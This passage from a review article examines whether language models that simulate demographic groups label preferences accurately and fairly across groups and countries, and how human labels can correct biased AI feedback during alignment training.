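| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

The models correctly treated Black annotators as more sensitive to offensive comments, but exaggerated the difference by about half. They also treated women as more sensitive, although women's average rating was almost the same as the overall average. On politeness, Asian annotators gave lower ratings than average, but adding an Asian profile raised the models' ratings. This didn't worsen the overall match, because without the profile the models rated the emails as much less polite than people did, so any increase brought them closer. An improvement after adding a profile therefore doesn't prove that the model has learned anything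 about the group.

Larger models matched the annotators better overall but gained no more from a profile than smaller ones. When the profile was worded so that the model stated the demographic details itself, as if answering an interviewer, the profile's average effect on instruction-tuned models became negative for all 16 groups.

### Audits that found small gaps or none

Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, reached a much more reassuring conclusion. They had GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash label texts from four datasets, two about toxicity, one about offensiveness and one about politeness. The models received no profile. The researchers then checked whether each model's label was identical to each annotator's, and whether the annotator's gender, race or education predicted agreement.

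The estimated probabilities of agreement ranged from 0.46 to 0.55, and the group the models agreed with more varied by dataset. The models agreed more with White annotators on offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-White annotators on one of the toxicity datasets. Disagreement among the human annotators predicted a model's agreement far better than demographics did. Brown and colleagues conclude that underrepresentation of particular groups is not a substantial concern in this kind of data.

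This study and *LLM-as-a-Demographic* conflict less than their conclusions suggest. They used the same offensiveness and politeness data, and in both studies the models were closer to White annotators on both tasks, to less-educated annotators on offensiveness, and to college-educated annotators on politeness. The studies disagree mainly about how much gaps of this size matter.

A small gap between groups can matter when overall accuracy is low. On the scale that Brown and colleagues use, 0.5 appears to mean that group membership makes no difference. If so, 0.55 means that the odds of agreement are about 1.2 times as high for one group as for the other, as with agreement rates of roughly 65% and 60%. If preference labels had those accuracy rates and their errors were random, the first group's effective voting weight would be almost one and a half times the second's. At accuracy rates of 95%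 and 90%, the first group's weight would be only about one eighth greater.

Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, found that ratings by OpenAI's o3-mini didn't match any demographic group's ratings significantly better than another's. They needed a model to stand in for members of the public in judging how well various policies might reduce the harms of AI. To check o3-mini, they had 109 people in the United States each rate six short scenarios for severity, the number of people affected and plausibility. The model's ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with people's on severity, 0.71 on the number affected and 0.62 on plausibility.

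This test could have detected only a large gap. About 13 participants were Black and about 13 were Asian, and people's ratings were very noisy. In an earlier set of ratings of similar scenarios, reliability between raters averaged 0.07, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The groups' ratings also didn't differ significantly, which left little room for the model to match one group better than another.

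### Accuracy across 59 countries

*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* compares simulated and real answers to 160 questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people about subjects such as family, religion and politics. Nine open models, all released in 2024 or earlier, answered as people from 59 countries. Each profile contained a country and two details from gender, age, education and income. These profiles formed 2,420 groups, each with more than ten real respondents.

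The researchers recorded the probability that a model gave to each answer and compared it with the group's real answers, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i\log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}, \qquad M_i = \frac{P_i+Q_i}{2}$$

P is the model's distribution, Q is the human one, and M is the average of the two. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Accuracy is one minus the divergence.

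For example, one question asked how much people trust their family. About 60% of Americans and more than 95% of Iraqis answered "trust completely". The model GLM-4-9B predicted around 40% for both countries. If we treat all other answers as one option, the prediction's accuracy is about 0.97 for the United States and 0.72 for Iraq.

To measure inequality, the researchers averaged accuracy within each country and calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation between countries divided by their mean. For example, two countries with accuracies of 0.72 and 0.76 have a mean of 0.74, a standard deviation of 0.02 and a coefficient of about 0.027. If the accuracies were 0.70 and 0.78, the mean would be the same but the coefficient would double to 0.054. The nine models had coefficients from 0.0286 to 0.0546, roughly the range between these two examples. The table shows five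 of the models.

| Model | Average accuracy | Gap between best and worst country | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3-6B | 0.675 | 0.096 | 0.0286 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.627 | 0.101 | 0.0363 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.623 | 0.121 | 0.0450 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.739 | 0.140 | 0.0486 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.602 | 0.122 | 0.0546 |

The most accurate model, GLM-4-9B, was not the most equal, probably because it tends to default to American answers. On more than half of the questions, its simulated Iraqis answered more like real Americans than like real Iraqis. Such a model can be very accurate for countries that resemble the United States, which raises its average, and still do badly for those that don't. The researchers suggest that web text overrepresents some countries and underrepresents others, so the model reproduces the views most common in its training data even when the profile names a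 different country. These errors lean toward what the theory section calls a default person.

A model whose accuracy is more equal across countries isn't necessarily more accurate for the worst-served country. The published gaps and ratios imply that GLM-4-9B had an accuracy of about 0.66 for its worst country, compared with about 0.62 for ChatGLM3-6B, the most equal model. Switching from GLM-4-9B to ChatGLM3-6B would narrow the differences between countries mostly by lowering accuracy for the best-served ones. A developer who cares about the worst-served countries needs to know the lowest accuracy as well as the spread.

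The ranking of the models by equality also depends on how the researchers weighted the questions. They gave equal weight to each of 11 subject areas. When each question had equal weight instead, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.57 with the original. The ranking of countries by accuracy changed much less, with a correlation of 0.94.

### Wealth, language and added information

The models simulated people in Australia, North America and Europe more accurately than people in Middle Eastern countries such as Egypt, Jordan and Iraq. For most models, accuracy rose with a country's GDP per person, internet use, innovation index score and quality of government. It was also higher in countries with more individualistic cultures. These characteristics tend to occur together, so the correlations can't show which of them matters, or whether they all reflect how much text a country contributes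 to training data. The researchers found similarly unequal accuracy on a second international survey, although it covered only 20 countries, more than half of them in Europe.

They then tried several ways to make the simulations more accurate and more equal. Asking questions in Arabic, Chinese or Spanish generally raised accuracy for countries where people speak those languages. For example, when people were asked to choose between freedom and security, 90% of Jordanians chose security and 70% of Americans chose freedom. Qwen2.5-72B gave freedom a probability of 100% when asked in English to answer as Jordanians, but gave security 79% when asked in Arabic. The gains were fairly even across languages for only four of the eight models tested. For the other four, they went mainly to particular language groups, which shifted the inequality between groups instead of reducing it.

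Showing the model how the same group had really answered three related questions before each new one worked better. When a keyword search selected those questions, GLM-4-9B's average accuracy rose from 0.739 to 0.768 and its coefficient of variation fell from 0.0486 to 0.0255. Most other models also became more accurate and more equal. But when Qwen2.5-7B expanded the search query in its own words, its coefficient of variation rose from 0.0446 to 0.0716, even though its accuracy improved from 0.539 to 0.573. The researchers suggest that the expanded query can retrieve information that confirms what the model already assumed. All these methods require real survey data from the group, which may be hardest to get for the groups that need it most.

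The researchers also trained five models on preference labels, using either human labels from a public Anthropic dataset or a version that GPT had annotated. They trained each model with both DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt, which gave ten comparisons between human and GPT labels. Human labels led to higher accuracy on the survey in eight comparisons, the same in one and lower in one, but the typical difference was only about one percentage point. Human labels also led to more equal accuracy in seven comparisons.

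Neither kind of label was good for value simulation overall. Three of the models were also in the main test, before this training. All 12 of their trained versions were less accurate than the originals, and ten were less equal. The GPT labels came from a labeler with no country profile, so this experiment doesn't show the effect of labels from simulators of people in each country.

### Richer profiles and gaps between groups

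*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tests how much more a model can learn about a person from a detailed profile than from demographics. An AI interviewed each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours on their lives and views on society. Participants also completed surveys and played economic games for real money, then answered the same questions again two weeks later. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 simulates each participant from different parts of this information.

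The main test used 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

| What the simulator received | Share of answers it matched |
|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Participants' own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

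Always choosing the most common answer to each question would have matched 59.3% of answers, so the demographic profile barely helped. Combining the interview and survey closed about 65% of the gap between the demographic simulator and people's self-consistency. The interview simulator still matched 67.1% of answers when a random 80% of each transcript was removed.

The richer profiles didn't improve predictions in the economic games, in which participants decided, for example, how much money to share. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with the interview and survey. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave about the same error. Detailed self-reports can therefore improve predictions of survey answers without improving predictions of behavior.

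Park and colleagues also measured the gap in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups. The table gives this gap on the General Social Survey in percentage points. The last column shows how much the groups differed in how consistently their members answered the same questions two weeks apart.

| Groups divided by | Demographic simulator | Interview and survey simulator | People's own consistency |
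|---|---|---|---|
| Political ideology | 7.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Education | 6.9 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Income | 3.7 | 2.6 | 3.9 |

With the richer profiles, these gaps were no larger than the differences in how consistently people answered, which suggests that much of the remaining gaps could come from some groups being less predictable than others. But the figures don't show which groups were simulated most and least accurately, so the group that is hardest to simulate may not be the least consistent one.

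The improvement didn't extend to every comparison. Gaps by gender were below one point with every kind of profile. Gaps by race ranged from 1.8 to 3.6 points, and the gap was significantly larger with the interview alone than with demographics, by 1.8 points. The gap by religious attendance rose from 2.7 points with demographics to 3.9 with the interview and survey.

Richer profiles help partly because they make the simulator rely less on a generic person. Park and colleagues also asked the model to answer with no information about anyone. The demographic simulator agreed with these generic answers 75% of the time, but with the person it was simulating 61% of the time. With the interview and survey, agreement with the generic answers fell to 64% and agreement with the person rose to 73%.

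### Why the audits disagree

The audits differ in what they measured and in whether the model had a profile.

| Audit | Human data | Groups compared | Profile | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occhipinti and colleagues | Ratings of text | Gender, age, race, education | With and without | Closest to White annotators; profiles helped some groups and hurt others |
| Brown and colleagues | Labels and ratings of text | Two groups each for gender, race and education | Without | Small gaps that changed direction between datasets |
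| Barnett and colleagues | Ratings of scenarios | Gender, race, age | Without | No significant gap |
| *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* | Survey answers | 59 countries | With | Lower accuracy for poorer countries |
| Park and colleagues | Survey answers, personality, games | Ideology, race, gender, education, income, religious attendance | With | Richer profiles narrowed several gaps, but not all |

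The two most reassuring audits tested models without a profile, so they are evidence about AI labelers but can't rule out the harm that *LLM-as-a-Demographic* found when a model answered as a member of a group.

The choice of groups also affects an audit's result. Brown and colleagues combined all non-White annotators into one group, which can hide opposite errors. On politeness, for example, half of the instruction-tuned models in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* matched Asian annotators best, while all of them matched Black annotators less well than White ones. Answers differ more between countries than between demographic groups, so an audit by country has larger differences to detect. In the World Values Survey, the average divergence between the answers of two otherwise similar groups was 0.48 if they came from different countries, 0.21 if they differed in gender, and between 0.27 and 0.29 if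 they differed in age, education or income.

Audits also disagree because some compare a model with individuals and others compare it with a group's distribution. In the earlier example of a 60–40 split, random guesses in those proportions reproduced the split but matched only 52% of individuals. In a group that splits 90–10, the same method would match 82%. An audit that scores individual matches would therefore find a 30-point gap between the two groups, while one that compares distributions would find none.

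Divided opinion within countries doesn't seem to explain why accuracy differs between them. The 59-country study measured how much the answers of different demographic groups varied within each country and found no consistent relationship with accuracy (the median correlation across the nine models was 0.13). For example, a model got Iraqis' answers about trusting their family wrong even though those answers were nearly unanimous.

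Members of some groups also repeat their own earlier answers less consistently than members of others, as the self-consistency figures in Park and colleagues' study show, and this limits how often even a very good simulator can match them. Adjusting the gap between groups for this difference gives a fairer test of the simulator's skill, but the unadjusted flip rate determines how much a group's simulated labels count when a developer pools them.

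It is also uncertain how far gaps in ratings and survey answers carry over to preference labels. An error that raises both responses' ratings equally doesn't change which one is preferred, but an uneven error can. Suppose two responses should have offensiveness ratings of 0.30 and 0.35, and a profile adds 0.08 to the first and 0.01 to the second. The ratings become 0.38 and 0.36, so the label flips. Averages over a whole task don't show how large the uneven part of the error is. Gaps may also be smaller on pairs where one response is clearly better for everyone, and larger on contested pairs.

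## Policies trained on simulated preferences

Unequal errors in simulated labels harm people only if they carry over into the trained policy. A full test of this needs real people to state their preferences, which show where the simulator is wrong, and real people to judge the finished policy. Ideally, the same people would do both. This is expensive, so most experiments use a language model in one or both roles.

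### What the same money buys

Banerjee and colleagues compared human and synthetic preference data at equal cost. They trained three open models (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) to imitate the winning responses, then trained them with DPO on the pairs. They estimate that $1,000 buys 769 human-labeled pairs or about 98,000 synthetic chat pairs. They tested both sources at budgets from $100 to $1,000, and also tested human data at $13,000, enough for 10,000 pairs.

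Each trained model then answered 2,048 new prompts. For every prompt, gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, chose between the trained model's answer and one that a person had preferred in an existing dataset.

Most of the helpfulness gain from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending, and then the win rate leveled off or fell. Olmo's win rate dropped from 88% to 79% as the budget rose to $1,000, while the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. The best human dataset, HelpSteer3, barely improved the models at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000, it overtook the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo.

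On summaries, training on human data didn't match training on synthetic data for any of the three models. Llama's best win rate was 72% with synthetic data and 59% with human data. Qwen could already summarize fairly well, with a win rate of 41% before training. Its win rate fell to 20% after training on 230 human pairs and took about 6,000 pairs to recover. The researchers suggest that a small dataset can damage a skill the model already has before there is enough data to improve it.

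These results compare whole datasets, not just labels. For the synthetic data, a model already trained as an assistant wrote the prompts and both responses, so the policies may have done well partly because they learned to write like that assistant. The human datasets also varied widely. One consists of preferences inferred from the scores of Reddit comments, and training on it left all three models below their starting level. To isolate the effect of the labels, human and AI labelers have to judge the same pairs. They did so in the experiments by Lee and colleagues, where human evaluators rated the policies trained on the two sets of labels about equally.

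People supplied the labels in the human datasets but did little of the evaluation. Two of the researchers checked the judge on 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, the judge agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time, and they agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summaries, it agreed with them 78% and 66% of the time, and they agreed with each other 60% of the time. With only 50 comparisons, each figure could be off by more than ten points.

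The policies trained on synthetic chats wrote shorter answers than those trained on HelpSteer3, averaging 82 tokens against 288, so a preference for length in the judge probably doesn't explain their advantage. But on summaries, the labeler and the judge used largely the same written criteria, which may have favored the synthetic data. The helpfulness judge had instructions to give "the ranking that the majority of humans would give". Its win rate therefore measures how well a policy suits the judge's estimate of what most people prefer, and a policy that served a minority badly could score just as well as one that didn't.

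### Why policies can perform alike when labels disagree

*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) studied a much simpler kind of policy, which controls a simulated two-legged figure. It learns to stand, walk or run from labels on pairs of short clips of its own movement. The synthetic labeler was the task's scoring rule rather than a language model, and it always marked the higher-scoring clip as the better one. For the human labels, 50 people judged each pair, and the researchers used the majority's choice.

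In the first round, the scoring rule and the crowd labeled the same clips of mostly random movement. The table shows how often their labels matched and how well the policies performed after brief training. A score of 1 means a policy performed as well as one trained directly on the scoring rule.

| Task | Matching labels | Score with human labels | Score with synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 71% | 0.66 | 0.54 |
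| Walk | 75% | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Run | 58% | 1.01 | 0.96 |

The labels matched least often for running, yet the two running policies performed most alike. This can happen because the match rate counts every pair equally, while some pairs matter far more for training. Suppose only 20 pairs in 100 show a clear difference, and both labelers get those right but label the other 80 at random. Their labels will match on about 60 pairs. The random labels favor no particular kind of movement, so both reward models learn from the same 20 pairs.

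The crowd's votes fit this explanation. The crowd's preference was weak for most pairs, and people could call a tie. The scoring rule never produced ties, so each one counted as a mismatch, though not as an opposite label. The result for running was probably also close because the task is hard. After so little training, even the policy trained on the scoring rule had barely begun to learn the task, which left little room for a difference.

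Policies trained on human and synthetic labels performed about equally until the last of ten rounds of labeling, after which those trained on human labels fell behind. Their average scores from then on were 0.61 for standing, 0.80 for walking and 0.53 for running, compared with 0.96, 0.91 and 0.60 for policies trained on synthetic labels. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people could no longer guide the policy well once its movements came close to the target. But the test used the same scoring rule as the synthetic labeler, so the synthetic labels were correct by definition. People may have had a different idea of walking. In one example, the "walking" figure trained on human labels had both feet off the ground, so it was actually running.

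Keeping only the pairs people agreed on didn't help either. Training on the 100 first-round pairs with the most agreement gave a walking score of 0.56, compared with 0.87 for 100 random pairs.

Disagreement does more damage when it also affects clear pairs. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* flipped labels at random and trained a language model on them with ordinary DPO. Against a model trained on clean labels, the resulting model won 45.9% of comparisons when 10% of the labels were flipped and 34.5% when 30% were, where 50% would mean no loss. This case is more relevant to people with unusual tastes, because a simulator may misjudge them on pairs where their preference is clear.

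### A policy trained on invented people

Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy entirely on simulated preferences and then tested it on real people. Their method, few-shot preference optimization (*FSPO*), produces a policy conditioned on a profile, which consists of a handful of the person's earlier choices.

At each training step, the researchers pick one simulated person and put a few of that person's labels, up to eight, into the prompt. They then train the policy on a different label from the same person. The next step uses someone else, so the policy can do well across people only by inferring from the choices in the prompt what each person likes. The main version uses a loss called IPO:

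$$L = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2, \qquad h = \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x, c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x, c)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x, c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x, c)}$$

Here c stands for the person's earlier choices, and h is the increase in the winning response's log-probability during training minus the increase in the losing response's. The DPO loss always falls as h grows, but the IPO loss is lowest at a target value of h, which is 100 at the recommended β of 0.005. A version trained with the DPO loss did almost as well as the IPO version.

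The simulated people come from a dataset called Roleplay, which the researchers built for this purpose. They generated 30 short profiles for each combination of age, gender and location, 1,500 in all. GPT-4o wrote the questions. Anyone might ask some of them, while others related to a trait, such as retirement for older people. For each question, a model listed several viewpoints and wrote an answer from each. On learning to cook, for instance, one answer might recommend online videos and another a class. Using viewpoints and several models reduced the average similarity between answers from 0.94 to 0.71, where identical texts score 1.

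GPT-4o then labeled pairs of answers on behalf of each profile. It judged every pair in both orders, and the researchers dropped any pair for which the model's choice changed.

A short profile often contains nothing relevant to a pair of responses. If it doesn't mention diet, GPT-4o might choose vegan recipes for someone in one pair and a steakhouse for the same person in another. To prevent this, when a profile didn't settle a pair, the researchers had the model pick a response at random and add a detail to the profile that would lead a later labeler to the same choice. The model then relabeled the person's pairs using the longer profile. Before this step, GPT-4o's repeated labels for a pair were about as unpredictable as a 66–34 split, and afterwards about as unpredictable as a 97–3 split.

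One finished profile describes a 46-year-old journalist who cares about social issues, sustainable practices and new experiences. In the dataset, she prefers a comedy from New Zealand to a documentary about trees for a family movie night. A real person who fits this description might well choose the documentary, but the label in Roleplay can't be wrong because the journalist isn't real. The researchers made the profile fit the labels, whereas a simulator of a real person has to predict preferences that the person's profile may not explain.

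### Why invented people might be good enough

The case for training on simulated preferences comes from robotics. Engineers often train a robot in many simulated environments with randomly varied properties, so that the real world looks like one more variation. Singh and colleagues treat each simulated person as one of these environments. On this view, the simulated people must be varied enough for the policy to learn the general skill of inferring tastes from a few choices, but they don't have to be accurate copies of anyone.

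Variety isn't enough, so the researchers also worked to make each simulated person's labels consistent. If the labels followed no pattern, the choices in the prompt wouldn't help predict the next one. The researchers also checked how often the simulated people disagreed with each other and regenerated data when the disagreement was too high, because a policy can transfer what it learns from one person to another only if their tastes overlap.

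This approach may fail for people whose tastes lie outside the simulated range. That is a serious concern because the simulated participants in PRISM-X were far more alike than the real ones. Singh and colleagues argue that choosing answers at random produces simulated people who don't match the model's stereotypes. But the model wrote those answers, so the data could not include a preference that none of them satisfied.

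Given each person's profile, GPT-4o judged the policies' answers for simulated people who were not in the training data. The table shows how often it preferred each policy's answer to that of the starting model, Llama 3.2 3B.

| Policy | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Starting model with the person's choices in its prompt | 63.2% |
| Shared policy trained with IPO | 72.4% |
| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO, writing a description of the person before answering | 90.3% |
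| Starting model with the person's full profile in its prompt | 90.9% |

GPT-4o both labeled the training data and judged the result, so these figures show mainly that the policy learned to match GPT-4o's predictions of what each person would like. Personalization accounts for only part of the gain, because the shared policy was already 22 points above an even split, compared with 33 for FSPO.

The test with real people avoids the first problem. Singh and colleagues recruited 50 participants online, evenly split by gender and continent. Each participant chose between two responses to each of nine questions, and those choices became the person's profile. The participants then compared responses to 11 new questions. They preferred FSPO's response 68% of the time over the starting model's, and 72% of the time over that of a model trained only to imitate answers from the dataset. The researchers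 kept the responses similar in length, format and number of viewpoints. Simulated labels can therefore train a policy that real people prefer, at least for requests such as travel or podcast recommendations. The researchers excluded questions about values, on which people may differ more.

The human test didn't compare FSPO with a shared policy trained on the same preference labels, so it doesn't show how much of FSPO's advantage came from personalization. In a separate test on PRISM's human labels, FSPO predicted 82.8% of held-out preferences, compared with 61.7% for a shared version, which suggests the method can learn real differences between people.

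The human result is also an average over all participants, with no breakdown by person or group, so FSPO could have performed badly for a few people without the average showing it.

### A village with no real villagers

In *Who Benefits from Alignment?* (2026), Berber and Oğuztüzün asked whether training benefits some groups more than others. They created 5,000 synthetic people, called the 10th Village, with demographics drawn from US Census data and personality traits from psychological surveys. A Llama-3 model played each villager and, for each of ten everyday problems, wrote one option the villager would agree with and one the villager would reject. Five problems were about money or work, and five were mostly about relationships. The researchers pooled the resulting 50,000 preference pairs to train a shared policy from Llama-3-8B with DPO.

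Another copy of Llama-3-8B received each villager's profile, the villager's preferred option and the policy's answer, and rated from 0 to 1 how well the answer matched the preferred option. The researchers defined a villager's benefit as that villager's score after training minus the score before.

They report that more educated villagers benefited more. The coefficient for education was 0.0008, which means that each step up a scale of nine education levels went with an extra 0.0008 of benefit. The difference between the lowest and highest levels is therefore:

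$$8 \times 0.0008 = 0.0064$$

That is equivalent to one answer in 16 scoring 0.1 higher. The effect is statistically significant because there are 50,000 scores, but given the uncertainty in the coefficient, the total difference could be anywhere from about 0.003 to 0.010. Age and income had no significant effect.

Benefit was 0.075 lower for social problems than for financial ones, a difference about twelve times as large as the effect of the whole range of education. The regression implies that training raised the average score on financial problems by about 0.03 and lowered it on social problems by about 0.045. The effect of education appeared only on social problems, where benefit rose by 0.0019 per level. This made the loss smaller for more educated villagers but didn't turn it into a gain.

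This experiment can't establish an effect on real people, because Llama-3 wrote the preferences, was trained on them and judged the result. Suppose it writes the preferred options of a villager with a doctorate in roughly its usual style, but those of a villager who left school early in a style it imitates less well. After training, its answers might match the first villager's options better, and Llama-3 as judge would record a larger benefit for educated villagers. This would happen even if real people with and without degrees wanted identical answers.

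Berber and Oğuztüzün tested for circularity by removing or shuffling the profiles in the judge's prompt. The pattern remained, so it is unlikely that the judge simply gave higher scores when the prompt included an educated profile. But the options the judge used as the standard still came from Llama-3. A judge from another model family would be an improvement, although Zerhoudi found that different models share errors, which suggests that it wouldn't be fully independent. Berber and Oğuztüzün say that future work should check the synthetic preferences against human data.

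### From label errors to the people affected

Few experiments have real people at both ends, as the table shows.

| Experiment | Source of the training labels | Judge of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | AI labeler or human raters | Human evaluators, pooled |
| Banerjee and colleagues | AI labeler or human sources | Language model |
| Metcalf and colleagues | Scoring rule or crowd | The same scoring rule |
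| Singh and colleagues | Simulator | Language model, and 50 people, pooled |
| Berber and Oğuztüzün | Simulator | Language model |
| Kirk and colleagues | PRISM participants | Returning PRISM participants |

Researchers have separately observed that simulators make more errors for some people than for others, that random label errors can make a policy worse, and that a policy's behavior can depend on whose labels it learns from. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) collected ratings of model responses from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, and found that models trained on the ratings of different social groups behaved differently. The claim that people end up with a worse policy because a simulator predicted their preferences incorrectly is still mostly an inference from these findings and the theory.

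Some studies come close to testing it. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, the 59-country study, compared the effects of human and GPT labels by country, but its GPT labeler was not a simulator. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trained policies on a simulator's labels and on Roleplay's own labels, then scored the policies for each profile, including the worst-served 10%. But the labels it treated as correct were also synthetic, and the 13 people who compared the policies' answers judged them on behalf of the invented people in the profiles.

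A group can benefit less from training even when its labels are accurate, because pooling preferences can by itself put a minority at a disadvantage, as Chakraborty and colleagues and *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) both argue. To tell whether label errors are to blame, a researcher would need to train two policies on the same prompts, responses and mix of people. One would learn from everyone's own labels, and the other from the same set with one group's labels replaced by a simulator's. Members of that group would then compare the two policies without knowing which was which.

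Language models couldn't reliably replace people as judges. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), a study of a personalized research tool, real users revealed errors that model judges had missed. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that even reward models trained for the purpose correlated only modestly with people's ratings of personalized answers. Simulated users can also make a policy look better than it is. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, they inflated the success rates of models carrying out tasks.

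Testing with real people is feasible on a modest scale. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) compared two customer-service agents, trained with different kinds of simulated user, in 239 chats with 36 people. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which agent was which. A test of unequal error would need more people, because it has to detect a difference within one group and not just on average.

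## Mixing a few human labels with many simulated ones

A developer can combine human and simulated labels. At the $1.30 per human-labeled pair that Banerjee and colleagues estimated, human labels for 100,000 comparisons would cost $130,000. Human labels for a fifth of them would cost $26,000, and a simulator could label the rest for very little. The benefit depends on how the developer spends the $26,000. The developer can replace simulated labels with human ones on the comparisons where a person adds most, or use the human labels as a sample to measure the simulator's error and then subtract that error across the whole dataset. The developer can also decide whose preferences most need accurate labels and spend the money on those people.

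### Routing comparisons to people

In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) study which comparisons should go to a human and which to a model. As Ding and colleagues describe the method, it considers many ways of dividing a dataset between human and AI labels and predicts how well a reward model trained on each would perform. The developer then uses the division with the best predicted performance. The experiments covered reward models and best-of-N selection, in which a model writes several responses and the reward model picks one. They did not show whether the method also helps when a policy learns from the mixture through DPO or reinforcement learning.

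Routing human labels to maximize overall accuracy can leave a minority group's errors uncorrected. Suppose a simulator labels 900 comparisons for group A with 90 errors and 100 comparisons for group B with 35 errors, and 100 human labels are available. Most of group A's errors are on mathematics questions, so using the human labels there would fix 60 errors. Group B's errors follow no visible pattern, and relabeling all 100 of its comparisons would fix 35. A router that maximizes overall accuracy therefore sends every human label to group A, whose error rate falls from 10% to about 3%, while group B's stays at 35%.

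A simpler router sends people the comparisons on which the simulator is least certain. This works if the simulator is uncertain where it is wrong, but it fails for someone whose tastes differ from what their profile suggests, because the simulator may be repeatedly confident and wrong about that person.

### Measuring the simulator's error and subtracting it

Human labels can also improve the simulated labels that they don't replace. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, propose Debiased DPO, which is related to prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique for combining a few measurements with many predictions. It requires some comparisons that have both a human label and an AI label. The loss is:

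$$L(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\pi;\hat z_i)\;-\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\Big[\ell(\pi;\hat z_j)-\ell(\pi;z_j)\Big]$$

Here ℓ is the ordinary DPO loss on one comparison, ẑ is the AI label and z is the human label. The first term is the usual loss on the N comparisons that have only AI labels. The second term uses the n comparisons with both labels to measure how much the loss changes when the AI label replaces the human one. The weight w_j corrects for differences between the models that generated the responses in the two datasets. It is the probability of the response pair under the model used for the AI-labeled data, divided by its probability under the model used for the human-labeled data. If one model generated all the responses, every weight is 1.

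For a small example, suppose the policy can learn only a general preference for long or short responses. Let m be its log-odds that the long response wins. If a share s of the labels favor the long response, the average DPO loss is:

$$\log(1+e^{-m}) + (1-s)\,m$$

The loss depends on the labels only through s, so subtracting a difference in loss is equivalent to subtracting a difference in shares. Suppose the simulator favors the long response in 60% of 1,000 comparisons. On another 100 comparisons with both kinds of label, the simulator favors it 58 times and people favor it 43 times. The measured error is 15 percentage points, so the corrected loss trains the policy as if 45% of labels favored the long response. The human labels alone would have given 43%. The corrected share is higher because the simulator's labels indicate that this sample had a slightly smaller share of comparisons favoring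 long responses than the full dataset.

*DeDPO* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) develops a similar correction for image generators and shows that it is equivalent to changing the training targets. A comparison without a human label keeps the AI's probability g as its target. A comparison with a human label z gets the target g + k(z − g), where k is the total number of comparisons divided by the number with human labels. Suppose people label a fifth of the data, so k is 5, and the AI gives response 1 a probability of 0.7 where a person chose response 2, so z is 0. The target is 0.7 + 5 × (0 − 0.7) = −2.8. A probability can't be negative, but averaging this target with those of four similar unlabeled comparisons, each 0.7, gives 0, which is the human label. The correction therefore affects the unlabeled comparisons only to the extent that the policy treats them like the labeled one.

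Pham and colleagues prove that, however bad the AI labels are, the corrected loss equals on average the loss the policy would have if humans had labeled every comparison. The proof assumes that the human-labeled comparisons are a random sample of the whole dataset.

Accurate AI labels still help, because they reduce the number of human labels a correction needs. Xia and colleagues bound the reward that the policy loses compared with the best possible one. Apart from constants and a term for errors in the weights, the bound is:

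$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{\nu}{n}}$$

where ν is the rate at which AI and human labels disagree. To keep the second part constant, n has to grow in proportion to ν. If a developer corrected two groups separately, a group with a flip rate of 35% would need 3.5 times as many human labels as one with a flip rate of 10%.

### How well the correction works in experiments

In their main tests, Xia and colleagues took datasets with known preferences and simulated AI labels by randomly flipping 40% of the true labels. They then restored the true label on 20% of the comparisons. The baseline was ordinary DPO on the resulting mixture. In a further test, a 30-billion-parameter model stood in for the human and a 1.7-billion-parameter model was the AI labeler. Their labels agreed 62% of the time. The table gives win rates, which are comparable only within a row because the opponents and judges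 differ between rows.

| Task | Ordinary DPO on the mixture | Debiased DPO | DPO with all true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, small model as AI labeler | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

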